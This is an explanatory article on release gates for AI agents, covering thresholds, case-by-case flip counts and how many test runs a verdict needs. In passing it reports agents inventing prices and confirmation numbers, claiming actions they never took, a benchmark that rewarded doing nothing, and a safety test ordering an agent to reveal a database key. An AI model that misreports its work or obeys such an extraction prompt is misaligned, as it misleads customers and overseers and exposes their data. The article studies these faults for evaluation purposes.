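A gain on a lower-ranked measure cannot make up for a real loss on a higher-ranked one. If the shop ranks refusals first, the new version fails because it refused 80.0% of improper claims, compared with the baseline's 96.7%. But the rule also lets a small gain on the top measure outweigh any loss below it. With a margin of zero, a version that refused all 30 improper claims but answered only half of the routine questions would beat the baseline, which refused 29.

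A gate avoids this if it sets a minimum for the top criterion and compares the versions that meet it on the next criterion. *READY or Not* (2026) uses that order to decide how much supervision an agent needs in a company's workflow. The method searches for the cheapest policy on when a person must step in, among those that meet the limits on reliability and risk. It then freezes that policy and tests it on fresh cases. The shop could use the same idea to find an option its gate lacks, which is to release the candidate to answer questions alone but have a person approve every refund.

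| Rule | What can offset a loss on refusals | Verdict on the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average, threshold 88% | One success elsewhere per wrongful refund | Ship (91.5%) |
| Equal-weight average, threshold 88% | Four routine successes per wrongful refund | Block (87.6%) |
| Every check must pass | Nothing | Block (80.0% on refusals, minimum 95%) |
| Refusals as a hard requirement, then an average | Nothing, once refusals are below 95% | Block |
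| Priority order, refusals first | Nothing, once the loss exceeds the margin | Block |

### Fixed thresholds and comparisons with the baseline

A threshold can be a fixed number or depend on how the baseline performs. The validation tool in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers both. A developer can require a minimum value, or limit the change from the baseline, measured as a difference (candidate minus baseline) or a ratio (candidate divided by baseline). MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models, also accepts a fixed threshold and a minimum improvement over the baseline.

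The choice of measure matters most when failures are rare. If the pass rate on a safety test falls from 99.5% to 99.0%, the failure rate doubles, but the change looks negligible as a difference (half a percentage point) or as a ratio of pass rates (0.995). For rare and serious failures, a team learns more from comparing failure rates.

A fixed threshold misses any decline that leaves the score above it, as with Mastra's completeness score. Comparing the candidate with the baseline catches such a decline, but lets through faults the baseline already has. If the shop's current agent refused only 20 of 30 improper claims, the candidate's 24 would count as progress. *AgentDevel* (2026), a system for repeatedly revising agents, bases its gate on what each new version fixes and breaks, and prescribes no universal thresholds.

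Purely relative gates can also let quality slip over many releases. The same problem arises in medicine with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a small margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can repeatedly become the standard for the next trial, until much of the original benefit is gone. If the shop's gate let each release lose one refusal case compared with the last, correct refusals could fall from 29 to 24 over five approved releases. The agent would then be as bad on refusals as the current candidate. Some releases would probably gain cases, so the decline isn't inevitable, but the rule doesn't prevent it. A fixed minimum of 95% would block the first drop, to 28.

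*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials of the standard drug against placebo. A software team can do something similar by keeping an old, carefully reviewed version of its agent and comparing each candidate with both that version and the current one.

Spotify's rule for product experiments, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), limits the slide in another way. Every guardrail metric, meaning one that the change must not harm, has to pass a non-inferiority test, and no metric may be significantly worse than before. A small but statistically significant loss can pass the non-inferiority test and still fail the second condition. This works only if there is enough data to detect small losses, and a suite with 30 refusal cases doesn't provide enough.

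### What a hold is for

A gate with only two verdicts has to treat a version that misses a minimum by one case the same as one that misses it by ten. Adding a third verdict, hold, lets the gate treat them differently. The shop could ship a version with 29 or 30 correct refusals, hold one with 27 or 28, and block anything lower. Its candidate, with 24, would still be blocked.

Teams hold a release either because the evidence is inadequate or because the score falls between pass and fail. In *AgentAssay* (2026), a person reviews the release when the statistical result is inconclusive or the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour. More runs or more tests can resolve such a hold. Spinnaker has a "marginal" result between pass and fail, and its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for marginal. If a score of 85 is reliable, repeating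 the test won't help, and someone has to decide whether the shortfall is acceptable. A hold is more useful when it includes its reason, because reviewers then know whether to gather more evidence or judge the shortfall.

### Maiorano's gate in 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate with three verdicts in unusual detail. The gate tested a marketing assistant made up of eight specialised agents working together, which the company used internally before launching it publicly. Every merge into the main version of the code triggered the test suite, which grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. The gate promoted (shipped) a build if all five results met their targets, rolled it back if any result fell below 70% of its target, and otherwise held it for a person to examine.

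| Result | Target | Rollback below | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task success | at least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept in research conversations | at least 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Answers with evidence, where required | at least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |
| 95th-percentile response time | under 15 s | unclear | 8.0–14.6 s |

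The rollback threshold for response time is unclear. The paper's pseudocode treats higher values as better for every result, so it would roll back a build for responding in under 10.5 seconds, even though faster responses are better. The actual gate must have worked differently, since it promoted several builds that fast.

Over four weeks and more than 20 releases, the gate promoted 36 runs, rolled back two and held none. The rollbacks were the first two runs, where task success was 100% but only 50% of the answers that needed evidence had any, compared with 88 to 95% in earlier testing. The separate check on evidence caught this problem. An equal-weight average of the four percentages would have been about 87%, so a single threshold of 85% on that average would have promoted both builds.

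The record is less informative about the other four checks, because no run missed their targets. A gate that checked only evidence would have given the same 38 verdicts. Maiorano recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Removing the evidence check made the gate promote both of the "severe" failures, while removing the safety check changed nothing. The paper presents the first result as confirmation that the two builds were severe regressions, but "severe" here means that a build fell below the gate's own rollback line, so the full gate could not have missed one.

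No one independently judged whether each build was fit for release, so the study can't measure how often the gate missed regressions or blocked good builds. Maiorano points out that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs. But those runs used the same gate, mostly on newer builds, and there were no outside customers to report what it had missed.

The gate promoted 34 builds with safety pass rates of 96 to 98%, and the rate depended only on which suite ran. For example, it was 97% in all nine runs of the 59-scenario suite and 96% in all eight runs of the 106-scenario suite. The rate therefore didn't help distinguish one build from another. Maiorano explains the 5% tolerance as room for borderline queries, but a pass rate doesn't show whether the failures were borderline. One sample test is an order to reveal the secret key to a customer database. A build could obey it and still meet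 the 95% target by passing enough other tests.

The rollback line is also more lenient for stricter targets, relative to the failures they allow. An 80% target allows 20% failures, and rollback starts above 44%, about twice that. A 95% target allows 5% failures, but rollback starts above 33.5%, nearly seven times that. Under this rule, the gate would hold the shop's candidate, which scored 80% on refusals, and would roll it back only if it paid at least 11 of the 30 improper claims. Setting the line at a fixed multiple of the failures each target allows would treat strict and loose targets alike.

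Maiorano also compared the gate's scoring with human judgment on 60 single test cases, of which the gate's checks had failed 20 and passed 40. Two people and an LLM judge rated the responses without seeing those results. The judge agreed with the gate on 63% of cases, with a kappa of 0.13, hardly better than chance. The two people's agreement with the gate was also close to chance, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00. The kappa of zero implies that this person rejected the same share of responses, 10%, whether the gate had failed or passed them.

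Slow responses explain part of the disagreement between the gate and the judge. They accounted for 16 of the gate's 20 failures, and the judge accepted nine of them because nobody can detect slowness by reading the text. The judge also accepted all four responses that had failed for taking the wrong internal route. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the judge cover different kinds of failure. This fits the slow responses, but it is less reassuring about the 40 cases that the gate passed, because the judge rejected nine of them for faults such as invented product features, cut-off replies and stock answers to specific questions. The judge may be wrong about some of them, since its kappa with one of the two people was only 0.15. But if even half of those nine rejections are right, the gate passed faulty answers in about one in ten of the cases it passed. Because people rated single answers,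 the exercise can't show whether any build got the wrong verdict.

Later that year, Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, reported on 83 runs of a revised version of the gate, now with nine checks, which held 29 of the runs and rolled back none. The response-time limit had risen from 15 to 25 seconds as the suite grew. Response times had already reached 13.8 to 14.6 seconds in the last five runs of the earlier study. A fixed threshold protects against gradual decline only if the team doesn't loosen it. Rollback now required an overall pass rate below 60%, and the lowest rate in the 83 runs was 84.5%. Under the new rule, the two builds that the original gate rolled back would only have been held.

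The revised system also had simulated customers who pursued a goal over several messages. In one failure, the customer asked which option had the highest score and then told the assistant to apply it. The assistant named the right option but then explained where to find the setting instead of applying it. A test of single answers would have passed the first reply. Of 21 official runs with simulated customers, one earned a promotion, 13 a hold and seven a rollback. The promoted run had a pass rate of 70%, the minimum required. Under Maiorano's rule for combining the layers of testing, a rollback in any layer blocks the release. But only the fixed-question layer was connected to the pipeline as an automatic gate, so the seven rollbacks could stop a release only if a person acted on them.

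## Why can an overall score rise while the agent gets worse?

The shop's candidate raised the overall pass rate from 88.5% to 91.5%, yet it paid six refunds that it should have refused, five more than the baseline. An average allows this whenever the gains on the rest of the suite outweigh the loss. If a group makes up a share w of the cases and its pass rate falls by d points, the overall rate still rises as long as the pass rate on all the other cases goes up by more than

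wd / (1 − w)

Refusal cases make up 15% of the shop's suite, and their pass rate fell by 16.7 points, or five passes. A rise of 2.9 points on the other 170 cases would add five passes and cancel that loss. The actual rise was 6.5 points, so the overall score went up.

When a group makes up less of the suite, a smaller gain elsewhere can hide a fall in its score. If the shop added 200 routine questions, refusals would make up 7.5% of the suite, and a rise of 1.4 points elsewhere would hide the same fall. If a group had only 1% of the cases, a gain of just over one point elsewhere could hide its complete failure. Copying the mix of real traffic can make the problem worse, since the most dangerous requests are often rare.

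Reporting each group separately solves only part of the problem, because a group's pass rate is also an average. The candidate handled 43 valid refunds correctly and the baseline 40. The candidate may have handled the same 40 correctly plus three more, or it may have failed seven of them and passed ten others. Across the three groups, the shop's figures are consistent with anywhere from 5 to 17 pass-to-fail flips, which are cases that the baseline passes and the candidate fails.

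A pass rate leaves out which cases failed, how severe each failure was and how the agent reached its results. Each of these can get worse while the rate improves.

### Which cases failed

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how many questions a model can get worse on while its overall score improves. They asked each of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same 900 public test questions, 50 times per question. They called a question reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions. To check the method, they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and found no reliable changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

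Three possible upgrades and three sets of questions gave nine comparisons. The overall score rose in six of them, and in those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised all three scores:

| Question set | Change in score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge (500 questions) | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
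| Olympiad mathematics (100) | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Instruction following (300) | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

On instruction following, 34 questions improved and 25 got worse, but the score showed only a small gain. Accuracy on a whole subject can also fall while the total rises. In the same upgrade, accuracy on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%, while accuracy on the full knowledge set rose from 63.4% to 65.7%.

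These percentages are probably higher than an ordinary test suite would show. Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models often gave both right and wrong answers, since a question that every model always passes can't be used to detect a change. They also tested single answers, not agents with tools. But the pattern held in all nine comparisons, and even where the score fell, performance on some questions reliably improved.

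Averages over users can hide problems in the same way. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said that his team had focused on average and median usage before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and had missed cases where usage was much higher.

### How severe each failure was

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight. *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a 2026 guide from the data software company Snowflake, describes an agent that answers staff questions about loans at an invented British lender. The agent could recommend a default notice, a formal warning about missed payments, for a customer who has just said that they are in hospital. This could breach the lender's legal duties, because British rules require lenders to avoid foreseeable harm and to treat vulnerable customers fairly. A plain average would wrongly give this error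 the same weight as miscounting last year's loan applications.

How serious a failure is also depends on who or what reads the output. Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following answers twice, once strictly and once allowing for differences in surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the lenient score by 0.04. The upgrade caused failures for programs that have to read the answers automatically, but a human reader would hardly have noticed a difference.

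Weights can represent severity, but only if someone assigns them to single cases and not just to whole groups.

### Right answers by the wrong route

In an example from Snowflake, a fictional lender raised its minimum credit score from 620 to 640 in March 2026, but both versions of the policy remain in the agent's search index. An agent that reads the old policy will correctly say that an applicant with a score of 650 meets the minimum. It will also approve an applicant with a score of 630, whom the current policy rejects. If a test includes only the first applicant, the agent passes despite using the wrong document.

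Snowflake reports that the first version of its agent took a wrong path through the tools for 8 of 40 correct answers. The company then wrote more detailed instructions to address that version's failures. The new version fixed four of those failures but broke information retrieval for two groups of questions, while average answer correctness changed by only 0.024. This is a vendor's demonstration of its own product, with synthetic data and planted traps, so the figures don't show how common such errors are in real use.

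For an estimate from a public test suite, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the suite of customer service tests that also rewarded an agent for doing nothing. They counted a success only if the agent also passed six yes-or-no checks. The agent had to obey the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's direct questions. In the retail tasks, this rule changed the order of the models:

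| Model | Success rate | With all six checks | Success in all four runs | With all six checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Switching from Kimi to Mistral would have raised a team's success rate by seven points but lowered the share of tasks completed properly by eleven. Mistral often invented details such as prices and confirmation numbers. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never made the tool call.

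GPT-5 judged the runs for these checks, including its own, so its lead over the other two may be partly due to bias in its own favour. Such bias wouldn't explain the reversal between Mistral and Kimi. The researchers also read all 131 airline successes that the judge marked as improper and confirmed 94 to 95% of them for each model. They read only marked runs, so the review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

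This rule recovers information about how the agent reached its result, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it treats every violation as equally disqualifying. They suggest weighting violations by operational risk.

### Counting flips instead of averages

*AgentDevel* (January 2026) describes a gate that compares versions case by case. It treats an agent as software with one official version at a time. In each round, the pipeline runs that version on a development set and scores the results, using an LLM judge where code can't decide whether a case passed. The judge also describes the symptoms of each failure, without seeing the agent's prompt or code. A coding tool then writes scripts to find the most common failures and uses the results to build one candidate. The candidate runs on the same cases, and the gate promotes or discards it.

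The gate compares the two sets of results and calculates two rates:

pass-to-fail rate = cases that the baseline passes and the candidate fails / cases that the baseline passes

fail-to-pass rate = cases that the baseline fails and the candidate passes / cases that the baseline fails

Three principles guide the decision. A large number of pass-to-fail flips counts as a release accident. Fail-to-pass flips are evidence that the change fixed something. The fixes should mostly concern the symptoms the change was meant to address, and any new failures should be few and examined closely. The paper uses a "hit rate" to report how well the fixes match the intended symptoms.

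Here are the results on StableToolBench, a test of how well agents use software tools:

| Round | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-fail | Pass-to-fail rate | Hit rate | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.74 | Accept |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.78 | Accept |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | 0.41 | Reject |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.81 | Accept |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.83 | Accept |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.86 | Accept |
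| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | 0.52 | Reject |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.88 | Accept |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.90 | Accept |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.92 | Accept |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.67 | Reject |

The round 3 candidate fixed more cases than any other, and 14 more cases would have passed overall, but it broke 28 cases that used to work. A gate that required only a higher pass rate would have shipped it. In every other round, that simpler gate would have given the same verdict as the method, because rounds 7 and 11 broke more cases than they fixed and all the accepted rounds fixed more than they broke.

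The paper publishes no thresholds, and they can't be worked out from the table. A limit on the pass-to-fail rate can't be the whole rule, because the gate accepted a change with a rate of 0.7% in round 2 and rejected one with a rate of 0.4% in round 11. Requiring a hit rate of at least 0.7 would produce all eleven decisions, but so would requiring two fixes for every regression. Another team could adopt the principles but would have to invent its own rule.

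A count of flips also gives every case the same weight. If the 28 broken cases in round 3 were trivial and the 42 repaired ones were serious, accepting the candidate might have been the better choice.

### How well the AgentDevel experiment supports the gate

The paper also removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. These tests used WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites:

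| Version of the pipeline | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-fail | Pass-to-fail rate | Bad releases | Passed, development set | Passed, held-out tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 214 | 18 | 3.1% | 0 | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| Without the flip gate | 230 | 95 | 14.8% | 4 | 81.0% | 35.0% |
| Without the diagnostic scripts | 150 | 22 | 3.9% | 0 | 74.0% | 31.8% |
| Judge sees the prompt and code | 205 | 40 | 6.7% | 0 | 83.5% | 32.5% |

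Without the flip gate, the pass-to-fail rate was almost five times as high, and the paper counts four bad releases, compared with none when the gate was used. But it defines a bad release as a promoted change whose regressions exceed a preset threshold. The gate limits regressions, so a count of zero mainly confirms that the gate applied its rule. A fairer test would have used a measure of harm that the gate did not use, such as complaints or a separate review.

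The flips come from the same development set that the pipeline used to design its changes. The complete pipeline passed 78.5% of that set but only 34.2% of the held-out tests, which it used once, at the end. The original agent passed 17.0% of the held-out tests, so the changes did more than memorise the development set. But the 44-point gap means that an absence of regressions on the development set is weak evidence about other tasks. Letting the judge see the agent's prompt and code produced the highest development score of the four, but a lower held-out score than the complete pipeline.

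The version without the flip gate also scored 0.8 points higher on the held-out tests. That difference is too small to count against the gate, because the paper's main results put the complete pipeline at 35.5% on WebArena, 1.3 points higher than in this comparison, without explaining the discrepancy. Even equal averages wouldn't show that the gate is useless, since it exists to prevent losses that don't show up in averages. Judging the gate would require comparing how many held-out tasks each pipeline broke, which the paper doesn't report.

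Some of the development figures are also hard to reconcile. Fixes minus regressions come to 196 with the gate and 135 without it. All the pipelines started from the same agent and the same cases, so the version with the gate should have had the higher final pass rate, but the version without it finished 2.5 points higher. The paper doesn't give the size of the sets or results from repeated runs, which might have explained the discrepancy.

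The experiment shows that a pipeline can limit how many of the cases it checks go from passing to failing while the agent keeps improving. It doesn't establish whether customers would see fewer regressions.

### Flips between identical versions

Snowflake also ran the same version of its lending agent more than once. The averages moved by at most 0.03 between runs, but the agent called different tools on 11 of the 40 questions. A gate that treated each of those differences as a regression would have reported many regressions even though the agent had not changed.

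The grader alone can cause the same effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studies Arena-Hard, a set of prompts on which an LLM judge grades models' answers. Running the judge again on the same prompts and answers moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Instructing the judge to prioritize accuracy changed the outcome on another 6.7% but hardly moved the score.

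Xu and Wu used their 50 runs per question to check how often a single flip is misleading. For each model and question, they drew one run at random, as if a team had tested only once. Over the nine comparisons, 175 questions flipped from correct to incorrect. Based on the full data, 87 of these flips were reliable regressions, 26 were on questions whose pass rate had barely changed, 54 were uncertain, and eight were on questions that had improved.

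The single runs also missed most of the real losses. Of the 202 reliable regressions in the full data, 115 did not appear as a correct-to-incorrect flip. If a model's pass rate on a question drops from 90% to 60%, one run of each version will show two passes more often than not. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and raised false alarms on 25% of those that hadn't.

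Only 0.3 to 0.7% of previously passing cases failed in AgentDevel's accepted rounds, which is surprisingly few. In Xu and Wu's single runs, even questions with practically unchanged pass rates flipped to incorrect 1.4% of the time. StableToolBench is designed for reproducible results, which may partly explain the difference, but without repeated runs nobody can tell which of the two to five flips per round were real.

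Real gains and losses partly cancel in an average, and so do chance differences. A list of flips, the cases whose result changed between versions, keeps both. A developer can still use the list to read the transcripts of the failed cases and rerun them. But a single flip is poor evidence for automatically blocking a release, because it may be due to chance.

### The case for one number

People who run experiments on websites have long argued for deciding by a single metric. In these experiments, called A/B tests, some users get the old version of a page and others the new one, and the team compares how the two groups behave. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) recommends computing hundreds of metrics to learn from but deciding by one, the overall evaluation criterion, which should combine the results that matter and predict the organisation's long-term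 goals.

People who favor a single score do so mainly because changes often improve one metric and hurt another, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. A formula makes that trade-off visible and applies it to every change alike. Without one, a team has to decide again for each change, possibly under pressure to release. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?* says that weighted combinations of this kind require people to agree on the relative weights.

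A fixed formula also makes it harder for people to pick the evidence that suits them. The shop's developer could defend her change by pointing to routine questions, and a colleague could attack it by pointing to refusals. Neither can do that if both accepted the formula beforehand. Comparing separate metrics also produces more false alarms, as Kohavi and Longbotham mention. If a team compares 20 independent metrics and accepts a 5% chance of a false difference on each, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%.

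A single score reflects an agent's general ability fairly well, but is a much weaker guide to its performance on particular tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses the results of 16 AI systems on thousands of agent tasks. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single underlying factor accounts for 67.1% of the variation in scores between whole benchmarks. The same factor accounts for only 32.0% of the variation at the level of individual tasks. A gate has to detect changes on particular tasks, and it usually compares two versions of one agent, whose general ability may be almost the same.

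The score on a single criterion can also rise while the product gets worse. Kohavi and Longbotham warn against judging a search engine by its short-term share of all searches, because a worse engine makes people search more often before they find an answer. They prefer visits per user.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tested advertisements with extra links to raise revenue per user without degrading the main measures of user engagement. The first design raised revenue but harmed those measures and slowed the page. A plain sum of revenue and engagement might have approved it, but the condition on engagement worked as a hard requirement. The team then made room for the links by showing fewer advertisements per search, and the feature earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users.

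*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, a paper from Spotify, argues that an overall criterion typically trades off measures of success and seldom includes the quality checks or the metrics that must not get worse. It adds that large companies may be too varied for one criterion to cover the whole business. The argument for a single number therefore applies only to results that a team is willing to trade against each other.

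### When each release beats the last one

A team that distrusts averages might instead ship a new version of its agent if that version does better on most tests. This rule can also fail, as shown by social choice theory, which studies how to combine many rankings into one. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are voters and the AI models are candidates. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine numerical scores, from ordinal ones, which combine only the rankings on each task.

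Ordinal benchmarks are subject to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) restates it for AI tests. With two or more tests and at least three models, no rule for combining the tests' rankings can satisfy all of the following conditions. The rule should accept any possible set of rankings and return a consistent order. If every test ranks A above B, the overall result should too. The order of A and B should depend only on how the tests rank those two, and no single test should always decide the outcome.

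A gate that compares a candidate with a baseline has only two versions before it, so the theorem doesn't apply to any single verdict. Over a series of releases, though, there are three versions or more. Suppose the shop ships whatever beats the current version in at least two of its three groups:

| Test cases | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine questions | 90.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
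| Valid refunds | 84.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| Refunds it must refuse | 96.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Version 2 beats version 1 on routine questions and valid refunds. Version 3 beats version 2 on routine questions and refusals. Both releases pass the gate, but version 1 beats version 3 on valid refunds and refusals, so the shop ends up with an agent that loses to the original under the shop's own rule.

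Gordienko and colleagues looked for such circles in published results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Searching over sets of three metrics, they found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the circles but makes the order of two models depend on which others are in the comparison. In 44 subjects, adding one more model reversed the order of two others. If a team ranks a candidate among all its past versions, adding an old version to the list could change the verdict.

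The same researchers show that such failures are avoidable, because majority voting gives a consistent order if the rankings have enough structure. It is enough, for example, that the models can be placed on a line so that each metric peaks at one point and falls steadily on either side. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined for this structure, 1,426 had it in every subject. A team can check its own results for it before relying on a vote.

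Unlike a vote, an average with fixed weights can't produce a cycle in which each version beats the one before it and the first beats the last, because numbers always have a consistent order. With equal weights, the three versions in the example score 90.2%, 86.2% and 85.0%, so the gate would have stopped at version 1. The weakness of a single score is that the result depends on the weights and scales, as when the shop's candidate won with pooled weights and lost with equal ones. Social Foundations of Computation, a research group whose software package *BenchBench* (2024) checks benchmarks, reports the same trade-off for all benchmarks with several tasks. The more the tasks disagree about which model is best, the more the ranking changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether weak models are included or which metric is used.

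A priority order with no margin for ties also avoids circles, by dropping Arrow's condition that no single test should always decide. In an election, that condition protects voters from a dictator. The shop doesn't owe its tests that protection, and it may want refusals to decide. If refusals had come first, neither version 2 nor version 3 would have replaced version 1.

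## How many runs does a verdict need?

The shop's candidate failed six refusal cases where the baseline failed one, and each version ran once on every case. Whether that is enough to stop the release depends on what the gate requires the results to show. One kind of gate ships a change unless the results show that it is worse. Another ships a change only if the results show that it is not worse by more than a stated margin, as in medicine's non-inferiority trials. When there are too few runs to tell, the first gate ships the change and the second blocks it. With a great many runs, the first gate can block a change that scores a tenth of a point worse, because the loss is statistically detectable, while the second ships it because the loss is within the margin.

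### Five flips out of thirty

Suppose a case-by-case comparison finds that the candidate repaired 15 cases and broke 9. An exact paired test ignores the 176 cases on which both versions got the same result. If the change made no difference, each remaining flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

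| Test cases | Pass-to-fail | Fail-to-pass | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 200 | 9 | 15 | 0.31 |
| Refunds it must refuse (30) | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| The other 170 | 4 | 15 | 0.02 |

By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A gate that blocks only on a significant loss therefore ships this candidate, even though all five flips among the refusals went the wrong way.

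A team could argue that the gate only needs to look for losses, so it can use a one-sided test. That halves the p-value to 0.03, and the gate blocks the candidate. But if the shop tests its three groups separately and divides the 5% threshold among them to limit false alarms, each group's threshold is 0.017 and the candidate ships again. If the candidate had broken four refusals instead of five, the one-sided test would have given 0.06, too high to block it even at the undivided 5% threshold.

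A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no change. Five flips in 30 are also compatible with a candidate that breaks a third of the refusals, since the 95% interval for the share of refusals broken runs from about 6% to 35%.

If the burden is on the candidate instead, with a margin of five percentage points on refusals, the gate computes an interval for the loss and ships the candidate only if the whole interval lies below five points. This candidate clearly fails. A candidate that matched the baseline on all 30 cases would also fail, because 30 cases without a break can't rule out a loss of more than five points. The shop would have to collect more evidence before it could ship anything under this rule. It might accept that for refusals and leave the burden on the gate for tone, where a missed regression does little harm.

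### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails a share p of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
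| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When no runs fail, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. To show a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does. The shop's baseline, which failed one refusal case in 30, could be failing almost 15% of the time.

A bound of 1% may still be too loose. If the shop receives 1,000 improper claims a month, a 1% error rate would mean about ten wrongful payments. The bound also applies only to claims like those in the suite, and it assumes that every grade is correct.

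### Comparing two measured versions

Measuring a regression takes more runs than checking one version against a fixed number, because both pass rates are uncertain. If the baseline passes a share p₁ of its runs and the candidate p₂, each version needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Here z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and z₂ is 1.28 for 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

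| Drop to detect | Runs of each version |
|---|---:|
| 90% to 80% | about 214 |
| 90% to 85% | about 745 |
| 90% to 88% | about 4,190 |
| 99% to 98% | about 2,530 |

The last row describes a doubling of the failure rate, which a team with a few hundred runs would probably miss. A non-inferiority test requires similar numbers of runs. If both versions really refuse 96.7% of improper claims, a team needs about 220 runs of each to show with 90% power that the candidate is no more than five percentage points worse. With a margin of two points, it needs about 1,380 runs of each.

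Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because hard cases are hard for both and only cases whose result changes affect the comparison. If the new version breaks 12% of cases and fixes 2%, a ten-point drop, a paired test needs roughly 115 cases.

For a fixed suite, a team can also calculate how many runs it needs from how much the overall score varies between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on 500 tasks and found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts per agent. For their steadiest agent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, eight runs would be enough to detect a one-point improvement.

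*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates how many repeated attempts at a single programming task are needed to detect a difference. Detecting the effect of a planned model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling apart the agents the paper compared on one model would take 39 to 113. A few runs were enough to expose large operational faults, such as a prompt cache that worked for an agent on one model and failed on another. The same upgrade helped one agent more than twice as much as the others, so a sample size taken from someone else's agent may be badly wrong.

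### More runs or more cases

The shop could reach 300 refusal runs by repeating its 30 cases ten times. If none failed, the team would know a good deal about those 30 requests and much less about the next improper claim a customer invents. The variance of an average over m cases with k runs each has two parts:

variance = (variance between cases) / m + (variance between runs of one case) / (m × k)

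Repeating cases reduces only the variance between runs of the same case. The number of independent runs that the results are equivalent to is the total number of runs divided by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per case and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between cases. If ρ is 0.5, running 30 cases 10 times each gives 300 runs that are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and more repeats of the same cases could never raise that number above 60.

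Cases can also be near-copies of one another. If the five broken refusals are all versions of one story, such as a parcel that never arrived, with different names and prices, they are closer to one flip than to five, and the p-value of 0.06 overstates the evidence. A team can group related cases and treat each group as one observation.

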